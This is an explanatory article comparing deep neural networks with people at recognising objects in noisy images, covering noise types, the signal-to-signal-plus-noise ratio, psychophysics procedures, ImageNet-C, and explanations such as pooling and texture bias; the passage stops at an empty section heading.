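# Image noise and object recognition: deep neural networks compared with people, and what training on noise can and cannot do

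## How is recognition in noise measured in people and in networks?

Image noise is random variation in the brightness or colour of a picture's pixels. Cameras produce it in dim light, and errors in storing or sending a file can produce it too. Vision scientists also add it to photographs on purpose, because they can control the amount. They increase the noise in steps until an observer can no longer name the object, and they record the level at which this happens. From the mid-2010s on, researchers ran the same test on computer programs that name objects and compared the results with people's.

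An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine the results of that arithmetic. During training, the network labels a photograph, and an algorithm compares the answer with the correct label and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. Another 50,000 photographs are used for testing.

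A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond to small groups of neighbouring pixels and its later layers combine those responses over larger areas. AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet, the standard networks of the 2010s, are all convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

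Networks are normally tested on photographs from the same source as their training photographs, and a network that does well on these can still do poorly on other images. Images are out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from the training images but the right answer stays the same. For example, a noisy photograph of a dog is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on clean photographs.

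### Four kinds of noise

Let x be the value of a pixel in the original picture, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and y its value after the noise.

Uniform noise adds a random number u to each pixel value x, giving y = x + u. The computer draws u separately for each pixel, with every value between −w and w equally likely, where w is the width of the noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues at the University of Tübingen (2018) used eight widths from 0 to 0.9. They first turned each photograph grey and cut its contrast to 30% with the rule 0.3x + 0.35, which puts every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65 and leaves room for the noise. For example, a light pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.59, and a draw of −0.2 then lowers it to 0.39. Up to a width of 0.35, no pixel can leave the scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At larger widths the program clips values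 outside the scale to pure black or white, which happened to 17.2% of pixels at width 0.6 and 44.4% at width 0.9.

Gaussian noise changes each pixel value x to y = x + σz, where z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most pixels change a little and a few change a lot, and a larger σ makes all the changes proportionally larger.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel fully black or fully white with probability p and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The changed pixels retain nothing of their original values.

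Phase-scrambled noise is different because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and each wave has an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). In natural photographs the amplitude falls off roughly as 1/f, where f is the fineness of the wave. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) averaged the amplitudes of 800 photographs, gave every wave a random phase and added the waves up again, which produced a cloud-like pattern. They used the average because the amplitudes of a single photograph might still reveal something about its category. The Tübingen experiments also include a "phase noise" condition, but there the experimenters shifted the phases of the photograph itself by random angles,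 which scrambled the object instead of covering it with noise.

### The signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio

A signal-to-noise ratio states how strong the picture is relative to the noise, and it has no upper limit: as the noise goes to zero, the ratio goes to infinity. Jang and colleagues preferred a bounded measure, the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio or SSNR. They blended a source image S with a noise image N to get the target image T:

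T = w·S + (1 − w)·N

Here w is the SSNR, a proportion, not the width above. When w is 0 the image is only noise, and when w is 1 it is only the photograph. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the Gaussian noise image has a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 42.5 (255/6).

Suppose a light pixel has S = 200 and its dark neighbour has S = 60, and the noise values at those pixels are 90 and 150. At an SSNR of 0.25, the light pixel becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 90 = 117.5 and its neighbour becomes 127.5, so the light pixel is now the darker of the two. At an SSNR of 0.75, the same noise values give 172.5 and 82.5, which restores the edge between them. The ratio of the signal weight to the noise weight is 1 to 3 in the first case and 3 to 1 in the second.

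The Gaussian noise image can be written as 127.5 + 42.5z, so a lower SSNR both pulls the photograph towards mid-grey and adds noise with a standard deviation of (1 − w) × 42.5. In the Tübingen experiments, the contrast stays at 30% and only the noise grows. The two scales therefore correspond only at an SSNR of 0.3, which also leaves 30% contrast and adds noise with about the same standard deviation as uniform noise of width 0.2.

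An SSNR of 0.3 in Gaussian noise does not make a picture as hard to recognize as an SSNR of 0.3 in phase-scrambled noise. Jang and colleagues note that they did not match the two kinds of noise for power or local contrast. Their design does support comparing whether the kind of noise that impairs recognition more in people also impairs it more in networks.

### One trial, step by step

The most widely used procedure comes from the Tübingen group. The observer sits in a dark room with the head on a chin rest, 123 cm from a calibrated screen. A small square appears in the centre for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze. The picture follows for 200 milliseconds and covers three degrees of the visual field. Immediately afterwards, a mask of random noise with the 1/f spectrum of natural scenes appears for another 200 milliseconds. The observer then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons,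 which show five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The observer is told to guess when unsure, and random guessing gives 1/16, or 6.25%, correct. Missed responses, which occurred in about 2% of trials, count as errors.

A session has 1,280 of these trials and takes 47 minutes without breaks. In the uniform-noise experiment, each of the five observers saw ten pictures per category at each of the eight widths, in shuffled order, and never saw the same picture twice.

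A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so experimenters must convert its output to the 16 categories before comparing it with a person's click on "dog". They assigned ImageNet classes to the categories using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of others, and ignored classes that belonged to none. In 2018 they added up the network's probabilities within each category and took the category with the largest sum as its answer. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, describes averaging the probabilities instead.

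Whether a network's class probabilities are summed or averaged within each category can change its answer. If one category covers 100 classes with a probability of 0.004 each and another covers two classes with 0.15 each, the first has the higher sum (0.40 against 0.30), but the second has the higher average (0.15 against 0.004). The argument for averaging is that a network's probability for a class reflects both how well the picture fits and how common the class was in training. If all 1,000 classes were about equally common, a category of n classes starts with an advantage proportional to n. In the experiment, though, each of the 16 categories turns up equally often. Dividing the sum by n, which gives the average, corrects for this difference. Geirhos and colleagues decided against instead retraining the network's last layer to give 16 answers, since every decision about the retraining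 might bias the result.

Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by picking 16 categories that are already ImageNet classes, such as hare, teapot and schooner, and taking the one with the highest probability as the network's answer. Their 20 observers also saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The Tübingen format is still in use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) keeps the 16 categories, the 200 milliseconds and the noise mask, and *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) adapts the WordNet translation to a choice among 12 categories, with 50 participants.

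### From accuracy to a noise threshold

Plotted against SSNR, accuracy traces an S: flat near chance when there is almost only noise, then a steep climb, then flat again near the observer's best. Jang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with four parameters to the points of each person and each network. A common way to write such a curve is

accuracy(s) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

where s is the SSNR, a the floor, b the ceiling, k the steepness and m the midpoint of the climb. The noise threshold is the SSNR at which the fitted curve passes 50% correct. A lower threshold means that the observer copes with more noise.

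An example with invented values shows how the threshold depends on accuracy without noise. If one observer's curve has a floor of 0.0625, a ceiling of 0.95, a steepness of 20 and a midpoint of 0.30, it crosses 50% at 0.299. If a second observer's curve differs only in having a ceiling of 0.70, it crosses 50% at 0.339. The second observer looks less robust to noise, but only because it makes more mistakes on clean pictures. Thresholds are therefore safest to compare between observers who do about equally well without noise.

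*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the Tübingen study, found the 50% point more simply, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measurements. An observer who scores 60% at width 0.1 and 40% at width 0.2 would have a threshold width of 0.15. A higher threshold width means the observer is more robust to noise.

Networks provide better data for the fit than people do. A person learns from seeing a picture, so each person saw each of the 800 photographs only once per session, at one of ten SSNR levels. A network's weights stay frozen during a test, so Jang and colleagues could run all 800 photographs through it at 20 levels. In a second experiment, they measured a threshold for each picture. Starting from pure noise, the SSNR rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds until the observer pressed a key and named the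 picture. Earlier correct answers earned a larger reward. A network's threshold was the SSNR at which it classified the picture correctly in 90% of fresh noise samples.

### ImageNet-C

Laboratory sessions are slow, and most engineers who want to know whether a network is robust never test a person. They use a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the ImageNet test photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 distortions, each at five severities:

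- noise: Gaussian, shot (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

With 50,000 photographs, that comes to 3.75 million images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019).

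For each distortion, the corruption error is the sum of the network's error rates at the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, expressed as a percentage. The overall score is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which is the average over the 15 distortions. Lower scores are better. ResNet-50 scores 80 on Gaussian noise, which means it makes four errors for every five of AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps a distortion that is hard for every network, such as fog, from counting for more than a mild one, such as a change in brightness. The baseline can be a different network. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) leaves it unspecified in the formula, so two mCE values are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

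A network can lower its mCE just by getting better at clean photographs. Suppose one network misclassifies 40% of clean images and 50% of distorted ones, and another misclassifies 20% and 45%. The second has the lower mCE, although distortion raises its error rate by 25 points and the first's by only 10. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its errors on distorted images before dividing the tested network's result by AlexNet's.

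They also set a rule that networks should not train on the benchmark's 15 distortions, and that anyone who does so should disclose it. They allow training on other distortions and give uniform noise as an example. This leaves a grey area, because uniform noise closely resembles three of the 15. ImageNet-C also contains no human data. It compares networks with AlexNet, so a low mCE alone does not show that a network sees as well as a person.

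### Is the comparison fair?

The Tübingen trial deliberately makes recognition harder for people than it is in everyday life, by showing each picture for a fifth of a second and following it immediately with a burst of noise, called a mask. The networks tested pass a picture through their layers only once, while the brain also has feedback connections and can process an image repeatedly. The short exposure and mask are meant to limit people to something like a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the mask keeps feedback as small as psychophysical methods allow, but it is uncertain how much remains.

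Limiting viewing to 200 milliseconds puts people at a disadvantage, so if they still outperform a network, giving them more time would be unlikely to reverse the result. A network that outperforms people under this limit has only been shown to beat them when they see an image briefly. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly wrote in 2021 of models exceeding "human feedforward performance".

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), from the University of Plymouth, helps to estimate how much brief viewing lowers people's accuracy, though only on pictures without added noise. The pictures come from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places. When choosing among ten categories, 25 people were right 86% of the time after 50 milliseconds of viewing and 92% after 200. When other participants had to type a name for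 the object instead, accuracy on whole photographs was 71% after 50 milliseconds and 94% with unlimited time. So more time helps a good deal on hard but clean photographs. It may help more in noise, where there is more to puzzle out, or less, if the information is gone, but the study did not test this.

The same study shows that the list of possible answers affects accuracy about as much as viewing time does. With nine options to pick from, people reached 86% at 50 milliseconds on categories where free naming had given 71%. CoCa, a model trained on captioned pictures, scored 70% when choosing among 1,000 labels and 92% with the short list. A choice among 16 categories probably also raises the scores of both people and networks, perhaps somewhat more for the networks.

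Shuffling the noise levels is a less familiar handicap for people. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that people tend to do better when each level is shown in its own block, so their curves may understate human ability. The networks had an advantage too, because the Tübingen photographs came from ImageNet's training set and the networks had already been trained on clean versions of them. This is unlikely to explain why a network fails in noise, but it is a reason for caution when one does well. Jang and colleagues pointed out the overlap and used photographs that were new to both people and networks. In the early Tübingen experiments, people also saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels while the networks got only the central 224 by 224, a mismatch the group later removed.

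Five students, one of them an author of the paper, seem too few to support statements about human vision. Geirhos and colleagues defended using few observers in 2021, when they tested 90 people in total but only four to ten in most experiments. They argued that a few observers with many trials each, on calibrated screens with exact timing, give better data than a crowd recruited online. Their argument holds for precision, since with 160 trials per noise level, one observer's accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Controlling the display matters more for noisy images than for most others, because a browser that shrinks a picture averages neighbouring pixels and so removes part of the noise.

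A handful of students is too few to show how much people differ. In the Plymouth study, 398 participants did the nine-way task online and averaged 86%. The 25 people tested in the laboratory at the same exposure had the same average, though some of the categories were different, so the online average seems usable, at least for clean photographs. The standard deviation between online participants was 13.5 points, so a small gap between a network and the mean of five observers could still lie well within the human range.

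In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to isolate the property they want to test, since people and networks differ in many ways at once, and to make the conditions as equal as possible. They caution that a mechanism that is sufficient for a task may not be necessary for it, and that one found in a single setting may not operate in another. They also advise against treating human vision as the standard. Exposure time, they say, has no direct counterpart in a program that keeps no memory from one input to the next, so human accuracy has to be interpreted together with the exposure time that produced it.

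In 2016 Ullman and colleagues trimmed photographs down to the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. Trimming them once more lowered human accuracy by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but machine accuracy on the same pieces fell by only 0.14. They concluded that people use features the machines lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the search but let a network select its own smallest pieces, and its accuracy then fell by 0.99. Their network was also newer, so the change in procedure may not explain the whole difference. Still, the original study used pieces at the limit of human ability, and there was no reason to expect the machines' limit to be in the same place. A noise experiment that tests only the levels at which people begin to fail could mislead in the same way, which is a good reason to measure both people and networks across the full range of noise levels.

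## How fast does accuracy fall with noise in networks and in people?

The first deep networks that researchers tested in noise were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, the VGG and ResNet families, and a few close relatives, all from 2012 to 2016. Their developers had trained them on ordinary photographs with no heavy noise added. The finding that networks fail in noise comes from these models, which are a poor guide to what machines can do today.

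*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet test photographs, ten from each class, distorted by noise, blur, lower contrast or one of two kinds of file compression. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). At 90, the networks labelled fewer than 20% of the pictures correctly on average. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the two deeper networks, lost accuracy more slowly than the other two. Blur reduced accuracy similarly, while JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100. Dodge and Karam remarked that people still recognize the pictures easily at a noise level of 90, but they did not test this.

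For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants studied 25 photographs of each of ten dog breeds and then named the breed in new pictures, with no time limit. The noise went up to a standard deviation of 200, because people in a pilot test still did well at 100. On clean pictures, people were right 92.9% of the time, about as often as VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. On noisy pictures, people did much better than all three networks.

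Each picture first appeared at its heaviest distortion and came back in a milder form only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer counted for all the milder levels too. Guessing therefore raises scores at the milder levels. Someone who guessed at random among the ten breeds would score 10% at the heaviest of the five levels but 41% at the mildest, after up to five guesses. A network that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from repeated tries. The bias can't explain the result at the heaviest level, though, because everyone had only one try there.

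Unlimited viewing time was a more obvious advantage for people. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, removed most of this advantage by showing pictures to eight people in a laboratory for 100 milliseconds each, too briefly for an eye movement. They also chose easy classes, such as flamingo and elephant. People named 99.3% of the clean pictures correctly, and the networks did about as well. With noise or blur added, people were again far more accurate than networks that had learned the classes from clean pictures. The short viewing time rules out eye movements as the explanation, but feedback within the brain could still have helped because a plain fixation cross followed each picture instead of a noise mask.

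### The curves for uniform noise

The Tübingen group used a mask. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues published exact figures for five students and three networks in uniform noise. The last two columns of the table show the noise width at which each observer's accuracy had dropped to roughly the same level.

| Observer | Accuracy at width 0 | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width for about 46% | Width for about 17% |
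|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The starting scores are low because even the pictures without noise were grey and had only 30% of their contrast. AlexNet scored about 84% on grey pictures at full contrast.

As the noise width rose from 0 to 0.1, people's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points and the networks' fell by 46 to 51. VGG-16 was 9 points above people without noise and 31 points below them at width 0.1, so its accuracy on clean pictures did not predict its accuracy on noisy ones. By width 0.35, all three networks were at chance, while people still got almost half the pictures right. People matched the networks' accuracy with noise three to six times as wide.

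The 31-point gap is also more than twice the standard deviation between people in the online Plymouth test, so it probably didn't arise because the five students were unusually able.

These widths can be roughly compared with the noise levels that Dodge and Karam used. Uniform noise of width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, so a width of 0.35 gives 0.20, or 52 on the scale from 0 to 255. Because the picture has only 30% of its contrast, this noise is as strong relative to the picture as noise with a standard deviation of about 170 would be at full contrast. People fell below half correct at about this level, which fits the pilot result that they still did well at a standard deviation of 100.

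### Where the gap was large, small or absent

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve distortions, testing VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 against people over 82,880 human trials. The networks and people were almost equally accurate when the pictures had their colour removed or each colour replaced with its opposite at the same brightness.

People were slightly more accurate than the networks at low contrast, when the photograph's phases were scrambled, and when the wave amplitudes of every picture were set to the same average.

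People's lead over the networks was large for uniform noise, blur, pictures reduced to their fine detail, and pictures turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It was also large for all three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which disarranges a picture so that it looks somewhat like an object seen from the corner of the eye. At one intermediate strength of this distortion in the 2017 data, people named 75.3% of the pictures correctly and the networks 38.3%.

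Noise was much harder for the networks than low contrast. In 2017, VGG-16 roughly matched people as the contrast fell, and at 1% contrast it was still right 17.5% of the time, when people were at chance. Lowering the contrast only makes the object fainter, whereas noise adds a pattern of its own to the picture.

### The order of difficulty is reversed

Jang and colleagues compared 20 people with eight networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, in two kinds of noise. In pixel-by-pixel Gaussian noise, the average threshold (the SSNR at 50% accuracy) was 0.255 for people and 0.535 for the networks. In phase-scrambled noise, which looks like clouds, it was 0.315 for people and 0.446 for the networks. Most of the networks' drop in accuracy came between an SSNR of 0.6 and 0.4, a range in which people's accuracy fell little.

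In Gaussian noise, people's threshold SSNR of 0.255 gives the picture 0.34 times the weight of the noise (0.255/0.745), and the networks' threshold of 0.535 gives it 1.15 times the weight. The networks therefore needed a picture about 3.4 times as strong relative to the noise as people did. In phase-scrambled noise, the factor was only about 1.75. The Gaussian factor is close to the factor of 3.5 between people and VGG-16 at 46% accuracy in the Tübingen data, although the pictures, categories and type of noise were different.

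The cloud-like noise was harder for people, while the pixel noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. This reversal is more informative than the overall difference in thresholds between people and networks. Many things can make one observer's thresholds higher than another's, including viewing time, familiarity with the categories and mistakes on clean pictures. Most of them should raise both thresholds, and none obviously explains the reversal. A network that was simply weaker than a human observer would still be expected to do worse with the cloud-like noise than with the pixel noise.

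Any system that combines information over an area should, like people, cope better with pixel noise than with phase-scrambled noise. In pixel noise, each pixel's error is independent of its neighbours', so averaging partly cancels the errors. Averaging a block of 16 pixels cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter and preserves the broad shapes of the object. In phase-scrambled noise, neighbouring pixels have similar errors, so averaging removes much less of the noise. Jang and colleagues therefore did not expect networks to do worse in pixel noise, and they concluded that the networks fail to pool information over larger regions when it is present.

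This argument has a gap, because human thresholds lie near an SSNR of 0.3 and network thresholds near 0.5, so the two rankings of the noise types come from different noise levels. Perhaps pixel noise is worse for any observer when the noise is mild, and cloud-like noise is worse when it is heavy. A brain-scanning experiment in the same paper makes this less likely. Eight people viewed objects at an SSNR of 0.4, and a program tried to identify the object category from activity in their visual cortex. In the early visual areas, it succeeded more often with pixel noise than with cloud-like noise. At that same level, pixel noise already impaired the networks severely, whereas cloud-like noise caused them to make mostly errors only at 0.3 and below.

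The dog-breed experiment had already shown a similar reversal. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise than with blur. Blur and noise have no common unit, but people and networks can still be compared because they saw the same pictures at the same settings.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later found another difference in how people and networks respond to kinds of noise. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, a much larger study, they tested 7,718 people online with 14 distortions. They used a standard formula to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each picture's visible information the distortion had destroyed. Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point, at about 0.8 for uniform noise, and steeply after it. The human curves for Gaussian,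 uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable. All four are pixel noise, so this does not conflict with the difference Jang and colleagues found for cloud-like noise.

Most of the networks came closer to human performance in uniform noise than in Gaussian noise, and the difference appeared in the heavily distorted pictures. None of the 21 models, which ranged from AlexNet to much newer ones, matched human accuracy across the whole range of distortion. Because Shen and colleagues could not control the participants' screens, they may have somewhat overestimated human accuracy.

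### The collapse onto one answer

As the noise increased, the networks also began giving the same answer to most pictures. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, although only one picture in sixteen showed a bottle. VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%.

Accuracy does not reveal this. A network that always answers "bottle" is right on every bottle and wrong on everything else, which comes to 6.25%, the same score as random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the categories:

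H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to category i, and the sum runs over all 16 categories. If each category receives 1/16 of the answers, each term is (1/16) × 4 and H is 4 bits, the maximum. If the answers are split equally between two categories, H is 1 bit, and if they all go to one category, H is 0. For AlexNet at width 0.35, H is at most about 0.7 bits, the value it would have if the answers other than "bottle" were spread evenly over the remaining categories. At widths of 0.6 or more, H was close to 0 for both AlexNet and GoogLeNet. People spread their answers over the categories at every noise level, even when they were mostly guessing.

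The networks' favourite answers on distorted pictures did not match the frequencies of the categories in ImageNet, and they changed with both the network and the distortion. The networks were therefore not just falling back on the most common categories, as an observer who sees nothing might reasonably do. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" in strong uniform noise but "dog" or "bird" when the picture's phases were scrambled. The networks that Jang and colleagues tested had other categories to choose from and favoured "hare", "cat" and "couch" in pixel noise. In both of their 2017 experiments, Dodge and Karam also found that networks not trained on distorted pictures concentrated their answers in very few classes, one or two dog breeds in the first experiment and a single class in the second.

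The networks' confidence was also unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues calculated the entropy of the probabilities that a network assigns to the 1,000 ImageNet classes for a single picture. High entropy means that the network is unsure. Entropy rose at first as the noise increased, as it should, but fell again in strong uniform noise, so the networks became more certain as the object disappeared.

A network's probabilities could in principle contain good information about the object but favour one answer too heavily. To test a simple remedy, Geirhos and colleagues had ResNet-50 draw its answer at random in proportion to its probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one. They then raised the "temperature", which makes the probabilities more equal. At noise width 0.1, where people scored 75%, the network's accuracy fell below 10% when its answers were spread as evenly as people's.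 Adding randomness therefore does not help. The result leaves open whether correcting only the favoured answer, for example by subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "bottle", would have recovered some of the correct answers.

### When networks beat people on hard pictures

One study from the period seems to show the opposite. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. Sixty students each classified 1,000 test pictures without a time limit, so six students saw each of the 10,000 pictures. The students averaged 93.9% correct, and the best network reached 97.0%.

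Ho-Phuoc sorted the pictures by how many of the six people had got them wrong. On the 7,929 pictures that all six got right, the best network scored 98.6%, so every network did worse than people. On the harder pictures, the networks mostly did better. Even LeNet, a simple early design that scored 80.9% overall, was more accurate than people on pictures that at least three of the six had misclassified.

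Part of this pattern follows from how Ho-Phuoc defined the groups, which guarantees that people score 100% on the easiest and 0% on the hardest. A seventh person would probably also have made a few mistakes on the "easy" pictures and got some of the "impossible" ones right. The easy group is still informative about the network, which got about 108 of those pictures wrong, roughly a third of all its errors. All six people had named every one of the 108 correctly.

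The hard pictures were mostly clear enough, but they showed animals that are easily confused, such as a deer that could be a horse, so they were hard for a different reason than noisy pictures. When Ho-Phuoc added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the two best networks dropped to 60.9% and 52.1%. One new participant classified 1,000 of the noisy pictures and got 90.1% right. A single person gives only a rough estimate, but this score is 29 points above the better network's, and people also did better than networks in the other experiments.

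## Why did standard networks fail in noise that people see through?

If people can name the object in a noisy picture, the picture still contains enough information to name it, so the networks that failed must have used that information badly. Researchers have looked for the cause in how networks combine neighbouring pixels, which details they learn to rely on, how they rescale signals between layers, and how their designers built them.

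### Averaging over neighbouring pixels

If n pixels carry independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. In Gaussian noise at an SSNR of 0.4, standard networks fail badly and people make few mistakes. The noise at that level has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 42.5 = 25.5. A step of 100 grey levels between an object and its background shrinks to 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is 1.6 times the noise in a single pixel. Averaging over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels divides the noise by √9 = 3, to 8.5, so the step is then 4.7 times the noise. The averaging also blurs details smaller than about three pixels.

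Averaging cancels much less of phase-scrambled noise because its errors are correlated across pixels. If the noise in every pair of pixels in the block has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With nine pixels and r = 0.8, averaging reduces the standard deviation by only 9%.

A convolutional network could easily learn to average, since a 3-by-3 filter with nine equal weights does that. Jang and colleagues looked for such averaging in each layer of VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers followed by three "fully connected" ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before it. They compared the standard network with a copy they had further trained on a mix of clean and noisy pictures. For each layer, they correlated the activity produced by a clean picture with that produced by the same picture in noise. The correlation rises with the SSNR,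 and they recorded the SSNR at which it reached 0.5. A lower threshold means that noise disturbs the layer less.

In Gaussian noise, this value rose through the standard network with a slope of 0.008 per layer (about 0.14 from the first layer to the last) and fell through the noise-trained network with a slope of −0.017 (about 0.31 in total). The two networks were similar in the first few layers and diverged from about layer 4. Noise therefore grew as it passed through the standard network, while the noise-trained network gradually removed it. In phase-scrambled noise, the slope was 0.012 in the standard network and close to zero, at −0.002, in the noise-trained network. This is what one would expect if the noise-trained network worked by pooling.

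Jang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity for clean pictures and tested it on noisy ones. In the standard network, the classifier worked slightly better in noise with the later layers than with the early ones, mainly because the later layers separate the categories better to begin with. So although noise disturbed the overall pattern of activity more in the later layers, the category was still easier to read out from them. The advantage of the noise-trained network again appeared mostly in the middle and later layers.

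Noise training changed the weights of layers 2 to 17, the later ones somewhat more, but hardly changed those of layer 1 or the last two layers. The network had therefore learned more than a blurring filter at its input. Brain scans were consistent with this. From layer 4 on, the noise-trained network matched responses in people's visual cortex better than the standard one did. Using responses from the higher visual areas that respond to objects, a program could identify an object's category about as well when people saw pictures in pixel noise as when they saw clean ones.

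The two copies of VGG-19 have the same design, so the design does not prevent pooling, but comparing them doesn't show why ordinary training fails to produce it. The slopes also don't explain why standard networks do worse in pixel noise than in cloud-like noise, because the standard network's slope was steeper for cloud-like noise. The difference in performance must come from the early layers or from something the correlation does not capture.

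In people, the eye itself may do some of the averaging. In the Tübingen experiments, 256 pixels covered three degrees of the visual field, so each pixel was about 0.7 arcminutes wide. A person with normal eyesight resolves details of about one arcminute, so the eye's optics probably blurred neighbouring pixels together. This blurring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the brain-scanning experiment, the pictures were three times as wide, and people still told animals from inanimate objects in 98.5% of the pictures with pixel noise, though that is an easier task.

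### Texture instead of shape

A network is unlikely to learn to pool information over large areas if small patches are enough to label its training photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks depend on such patches. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and several networks then sorted the pictures into the usual 16 categories. Of the people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

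Small patches contain much of the information needed to label ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches were arranged. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of the test photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. It takes much less pixel noise to disrupt the pattern of fur or feathers in such a patch than to hide the animal's outline.

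Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless for recognizing objects by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on these pictures, the small-patch network had the right answer among its five best guesses only 10.0% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did so 79.0% of the time. The training also raised the share of conflicting pictures in which the ResNet-50 chose the shape from 22% to 81%. This ResNet-50 recognized objects in uniform noise much better than the standard network did, although it had never seen such noise. It also did better on nearly all the other distortions tested, except blur. Training a ResNet-50 on both the repainted and the original photographs lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3.

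Repainting changes a network's preference for shape, but it also exposes the network to a great variety of surfaces, which could itself make the network robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and Hutmacher (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness. They concluded that the variation in style produces the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise warns against attributing the effects of changed training pictures to shape bias.

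The original networks already give some reason to doubt the shape explanation. AlexNet chose shape most often of the four but performed worst in uniform noise in the 2017 experiment, while VGG-16 chose shape least often and performed best. GoogLeNet came between them on both counts. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, and they differed in accuracy on clean pictures, but the order is the opposite of what the explanation would suggest.

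The conflict test may also exaggerate how much networks rely on texture. A network that follows texture when it conflicts with shape may still use shape when the two agree, as they do in an ordinary noisy photograph. The 2025 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* outright disputes the finding that these networks favor texture.

### Which sizes of detail matter

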